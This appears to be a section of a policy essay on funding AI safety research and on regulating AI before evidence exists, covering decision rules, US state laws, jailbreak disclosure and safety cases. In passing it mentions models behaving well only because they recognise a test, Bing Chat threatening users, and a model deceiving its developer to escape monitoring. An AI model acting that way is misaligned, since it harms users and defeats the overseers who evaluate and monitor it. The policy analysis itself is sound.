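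Defenders of maps can also argue that a map exposes neglect. Without one, researchers would still prefer quick tests of model outputs, and fewer people would notice that there was almost no evidence on behaviour and harm. This is plausible, but the childhood cancer grants suggest that publicising a need may not be enough. The funder would have to reserve money for studies of these harder outcomes.

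Funders can sometimes judge theory on the same terms as experiments, because theory can make experiments more accurate. If researchers learned how to tell when a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, many existing methods would become more reliable. In the first example, raising a study's accuracy from 80% to 90% increases its value from $2.0 million to $3.0 million, so the same improvement across 20 similar decisions would be worth $20 million.

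Other theoretical work doesn't yet bear on a specific decision. OpenAI defended its grant to the Alignment Project partly by arguing that fundamental breakthroughs may change the problem, so some research should be useful even if today's methods fail. A value-of-information calculation can't rank such work because nobody can list the choices it might affect. A separate budget is a better solution, although funders will have to use their judgement to set its size.

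There is little sign now that measurement is crowding out theory in AI safety. The Alignment Project supports several theoretical fields, and ARIA, another UK public agency, lists among its *Funded projects* work on category theory, a highly abstract branch of mathematics, and formal verification, which uses proofs to check that a system meets its specification. That risk would grow if funders adopted a gap map and made filling its cells their target. They could reduce it by checking a few years after each round of grants which decisions the results had changed, and publishing what they found.

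## What should policymakers do while evidence is missing?

Legislators and regulators often have to decide on a safety measure before anybody has tested it. They may impose something useless or harmful if they act early, but people may suffer harm that the measure would have prevented if they wait. More research will eventually show whether some of these measures work, but trials with people can take more than a year, and some gaps are impossible to fill with a responsible study.

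### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

People who call for evidence-based AI policy mainly want to avoid strict rules against speculative risks. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) says that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a similar reason when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. The concern is reasonable, because a filter required by law could block legitimate questions for years, and a law that names today's safeguards could discourage companies from replacing them with better ones.

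Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that a high bar for evidence can prevent that evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of the information and choose what to publish. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what caused them. Researchers also study what they can easily measure, and no data exists on an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it exploded.

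Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They add that five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article had industry affiliations that it did not disclose. A later note acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them.

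This history is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. The comparison with tobacco is also limited, because by 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas the evidence on most catastrophic AI risks is thin.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with a system, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce information and usually cost less.

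They list 15 such goals, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully met nine, and the UK and the US had each fully met one.

The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring in their article, but Casper and colleagues object that it gave regulators no particular role in any of this. So the main disagreement is about whether governments should force companies to produce evidence. On this, Casper and colleagues have the better argument, because companies have commercial reasons to withhold unfavourable findings.

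Process rules, such as requirements to report incidents or assess risks, don't produce controlled evidence on their own. An incident report describes what went wrong, and a risk assessment describes what a company did about a danger. Neither shows what would have happened without a safeguard, so a legislature that wants such evidence also has to plan a comparison of outcomes with and without the safeguard.

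### A decision rule with four factors

Whether to act before the evidence arrives depends on how severe the harm is, whether people can reverse the harm or the measure, what the measure costs, and how soon a study could report. A simple model combines these factors. Let $p$ be the chance that the measure works and $H$ the loss it would then prevent each year, counting only harm that nobody could repair afterwards. Let $c$ be the yearly cost of running it, $K$ the cost of introducing and then removing a measure that turns out to be useless, and $T$ the number of years until a reliable study reports. Acting now is better than waiting if

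$$T(pH-c)>(1-p)K$$

The left side is the expected net benefit of having the measure while waiting for the study's results. The right side is the expected waste if the study shows that the measure doesn't work.

Suppose a fraud filter has a 50% chance of working and would prevent $4 million of losses a year if it did. It costs $1 million a year to run, and installing and then removing it would waste $3 million if it didn't work. If a study will give results in one year, the expected net benefit of acting now is $1 million, which is less than the expected waste of $1.5 million, so it is better to wait. If the study will take three years, the expected net benefit rises to $3 million and it is better to act now. The longer the evidence will take to arrive, the stronger the case for acting now, provided the measure's expected benefit exceeds its running cost.

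The model assumes that the study will take place whatever policymakers decide. If everyone has to adopt the measure on the same day, no control group remains and the study may never happen. The model also assumes that policymakers will remove a measure that fails. If they are unlikely to, $K$ has to include many years of useless spending.

In an expected-value calculation, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a $10 trillion loss is worth $10 million, so anyone could justify almost any measure by imagining a large enough disaster. Policymakers can guard against this by requiring a plausible account of how the measure would work, along with some evidence from a surrogate outcome. They should also consider unlikely disasters that the measure might cause as readily as those it might prevent.

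### Applying the rule to staged release and disclosure

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of staged release, and the closest comparisons on disclosure don't separate the effects of publicity from those of private notice. Policymakers therefore have to judge both measures largely on the four factors.

| Factor | Staged release of a model with advanced hacking skills | Telling the developer about a jailbreak | Publishing the full jailbreak |
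|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of the harm it could prevent | High | Low to high, depending on the jailbreak | Low to high, depending on the jailbreak |
| Reversibility of the measure | The developer can end the delay at any time | The finder can still publish later | Nobody can take it back |
| Cost | Delayed sales and benefits | Staff time | Staff time and help for attackers |
| Time until evidence | Probably years | Perhaps a year for repair times | Longer, because attacks are hard to observe |

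The rule supports requiring a short first stage for such a model, especially if the developer intends to publish the weights. It doesn't support staging a release when attackers can already download an equally capable model, because $H$ is then close to zero. The case for a restriction weakens with time, so a regulator could set an end date for the first stage. It could also require the developer to report the misuse, faults and repairs it recorded in each stage.

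Whether policymakers should require disclosure before they have strong evidence depends on what the finding contains and who receives it. Requiring developers to accept private reports places little burden on them, so policymakers needn't wait for a trial. Publishing a working method for getting weapons instructions can't be undone, so policymakers should not require it without strong evidence. Publishing the error rates from a bias audit doesn't carry this risk, so policymakers could require companies to do it straight away.

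### Measures whose benefit seems obvious

Supporters of an AI safety measure could argue that its benefit is too obvious to need a trial. Doctors who think their colleagues demand too many trials sometimes make the same argument using the example of parachutes. No serious randomised trial has shown that parachutes save people who jump from aircraft, and nobody sensible would agree to jump without one.

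There is evidence that parachutes work, even without a trial. Almost everyone who falls from a great height dies without a parachute and survives with a working one, and the result is clear within minutes. If 1% of people survived such a fall without a parachute, the chance of five in a row surviving by luck would be $0.01^5$, or one in 10 billion, so a few uncontrolled cases are enough to show that parachutes work.

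Critics reply that very few treatments are like this, and that doctors have often been just as confident about treatments that failed. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were used as a surrogate outcome for the risk of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that two of these drugs increased deaths.

Most AI safeguards are more like the heart drugs than the parachute. Most people who ask a chatbot a dangerous question never hurt anyone, so an absence of harm after a filter is introduced is weak evidence that the filter works. Unlike a parachute, a safeguard also faces attackers who look for ways around it. In the trial by Gallegos and colleagues, labeling text as AI-generated did not measurably reduce its influence, although labels had seemed an obvious way to make readers more critical.

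Part of a measure's effect can be obvious without a trial. An AI agent with no access to a bank account can't make payments from it. Keeping a model's weights secret prevents people from downloading them, but it's uncertain whether this reduces harm, since attackers may use another model. A policymaker can reasonably skip the trial when harm is almost certain without the measure, the measure's effect is large and quick, and nobody can easily get around it.

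The parachute example also shows how a trial can mislead. If participants jumped from a parked aircraft, those with and without parachutes would do equally well. A trial of an AI safeguard could mislead in the same way if its tasks were too harmless to trigger the safeguard.

### State laws as a natural experiment

Several American states are introducing similar AI laws at different times, which might seem to allow a comparison between states. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the main laws in California, New York and Illinois. The laws' strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. California has since added SB 813, a law on independent assessors. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains the final text.

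| Law | Starts | Independent audit | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | No | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | No | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 | Every year | 72 hours |
| California SB 813 | 1 January 2027, with criteria for assessors due by 1 January 2028 | Voluntary | None |

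Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It is the first US law to require independent audits of large AI developers. A researcher might therefore hope to compare Illinois with New York before and after 2028, using difference-in-differences.

The comparison would probably fail because the developers operate nationally. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as a "de facto national compliance standard". Suppose the audits lead developers to improve their models, and AI-related incidents fall from 40 to 20 a year in both Illinois and New York. The difference-in-differences estimate would be 20 − 20 = 0, even though the audits halved incidents in both states.

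Other countries may not provide a clean control group either, because a company can use one policy across several jurisdictions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers the company's duties under both California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. One state's deadline can also affect how quickly developers report incidents in another. A developer that has to tell New York about an incident within 72 hours gains little by waiting 15 days to tell California.

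SB 813 doesn't solve this problem, because no developer has to hire an assessor. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Careful companies are probably more likely to volunteer, so assessed companies might have fewer incidents even if the assessments achieve nothing. Companies may also volunteer for legal protection, since a court can consider an audit in a lawsuit over harm, although the audit doesn't settle the case.

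State comparisons work better for measures that act where people live. If one state required its banks to delay suspicious transfers and a neighbouring state didn't, researchers could compare losses from AI-assisted fraud in the two states. Some fraudsters might move to the other state, but the requirement would still apply in only one.

### Writing comparisons into a law

Legislators can design a law to produce a comparison through phased duties, data access, mandatory reporting and review clauses, so they don't have to rely on differences between states.

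Phasing in a legal duty can create a temporary control group. Illinois delays its audit requirement until 2028 but then applies it to every large developer at once. A legislature could instead require a randomly chosen half of the developers to be audited a year before the rest. The small number of companies would limit what this could show. With six developers, there are only 20 ways to choose three for the early group, so even if all three audited companies did better than the other three, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20.

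Randomising subjects within each company would provide more cases. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lists ten subjects that a developer's safety framework must cover, including cybersecurity and incident response, so six developers would provide 60 cases. A regulator could order an especially thorough inspection of a random half and later compare how many faults remained in each half. The inspections might also lead staff to improve their work on the other subjects, which would make the estimated effect too small.

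Access to data determines who can make such comparisons. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly bought a generative AI platform under a contract that prohibited any "test or review" of it. The school had the clause removed only after last-minute negotiations. US federal agencies, by contrast, must make sure their contracts let them test and monitor important AI systems. Legislators could extend this protection to other buyers and to independent researchers.

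The Illinois law gives auditors access to unredacted documents, but lets developers restrict note-taking and copying. The auditors check whether a company followed the law's requirements, but don't have to estimate whether doing so reduced harm.

Mandatory reporting can supply the outcome data that studies of real-world harm often lack, but only if the law covers events that happen often enough to count. In Illinois, the theft of a model's weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception clearly raises the risk of such a catastrophe.

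A trial of a measure that halves a harm needs about 47 bad outcomes in the control group. Such outcomes will hopefully stay too rare for these reports to reach that number. Reports of near misses, such as failed thefts and blocked attacks, would be more useful. The Illinois agency's yearly report will also contain only anonymised totals, so outsiders won't be able to use it to compare developers that used a safeguard with those that didn't.

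Review clauses allow legislators to correct a law. The same Illinois report, due each year from 2029, can recommend changes. California's SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, according to the Governor of California (2025). Neither provision requires a comparison of outcomes with and without a duty. A stronger clause would name the outcome, the comparison group and the date of the evaluation, and would end the duty after that date unless legislators voted to renew it.

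The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier version of the bill that would have set up a state commission and allowed it to run voluntary pilots to evaluate its standards. The final law dropped both. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed the removal of the commission in August 2026 but still considered a state framework for assessors premature. If it is premature because nobody knows which standards work, pilots would have been a good way to find out.

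### Safety cases as another standard of proof

Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers should be able to give such an argument for why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

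The best argument for requiring safety cases while evidence is missing is that they move the burden of proof to the developer. A regulator who requires a convincing safety case can refuse a release when evidence is missing, whereas one who needs proof of danger has to allow it. Because the regulator can refuse, the developer has a commercial reason to pay for the missing study.

Anthropic has moved towards this approach. The California committee quotes the company as saying in 2024 that third-party testing would probably become a legal requirement, but that people first needed to build a trial version and "generate evidence about it". In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for rules modelled on aviation, with mandatory tests by qualified outsiders and powers to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. Evaluating the testing system itself, as the company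 suggested in 2024, would still be worthwhile if tests became mandatory.

In a safety case, a developer breaks its main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For a model with dangerous knowledge of biology, the developer might claim that its filter stops attackers from getting useful answers, that nobody can steal the weights, and that staff would notice and stop an attack in time. A controlled comparison could support the claim about the filter. If nobody has run one, reviewers can see that the whole argument depends on an untested assumption.

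Long arguments can be weaker than they look. If a case needs ten independent claims to be true and each has a 95% chance, the chance that all are true is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Adding separate layers of defence, by contrast, can make a system safer. If an attack succeeds only when three independent safeguards all fail, and each fails 10% of the time, the attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. But a single method may defeat all three, so the developer has to test them together.

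Developers also write these arguments about their own products, and may emphasise the claims they can support. Reviewers therefore need enough time, expertise and access to look for missing claims. Setting the standard according to the four factors would be more workable than demanding trial evidence for every claim. That demand would block every release, since no trial can measure the prevention of very rare catastrophes. A developer that wants to publish a powerful model's weights would need a full safety case with independently repeated tests, while one that can withdraw its model at any time could start with less evidence and update the case as results arrive.
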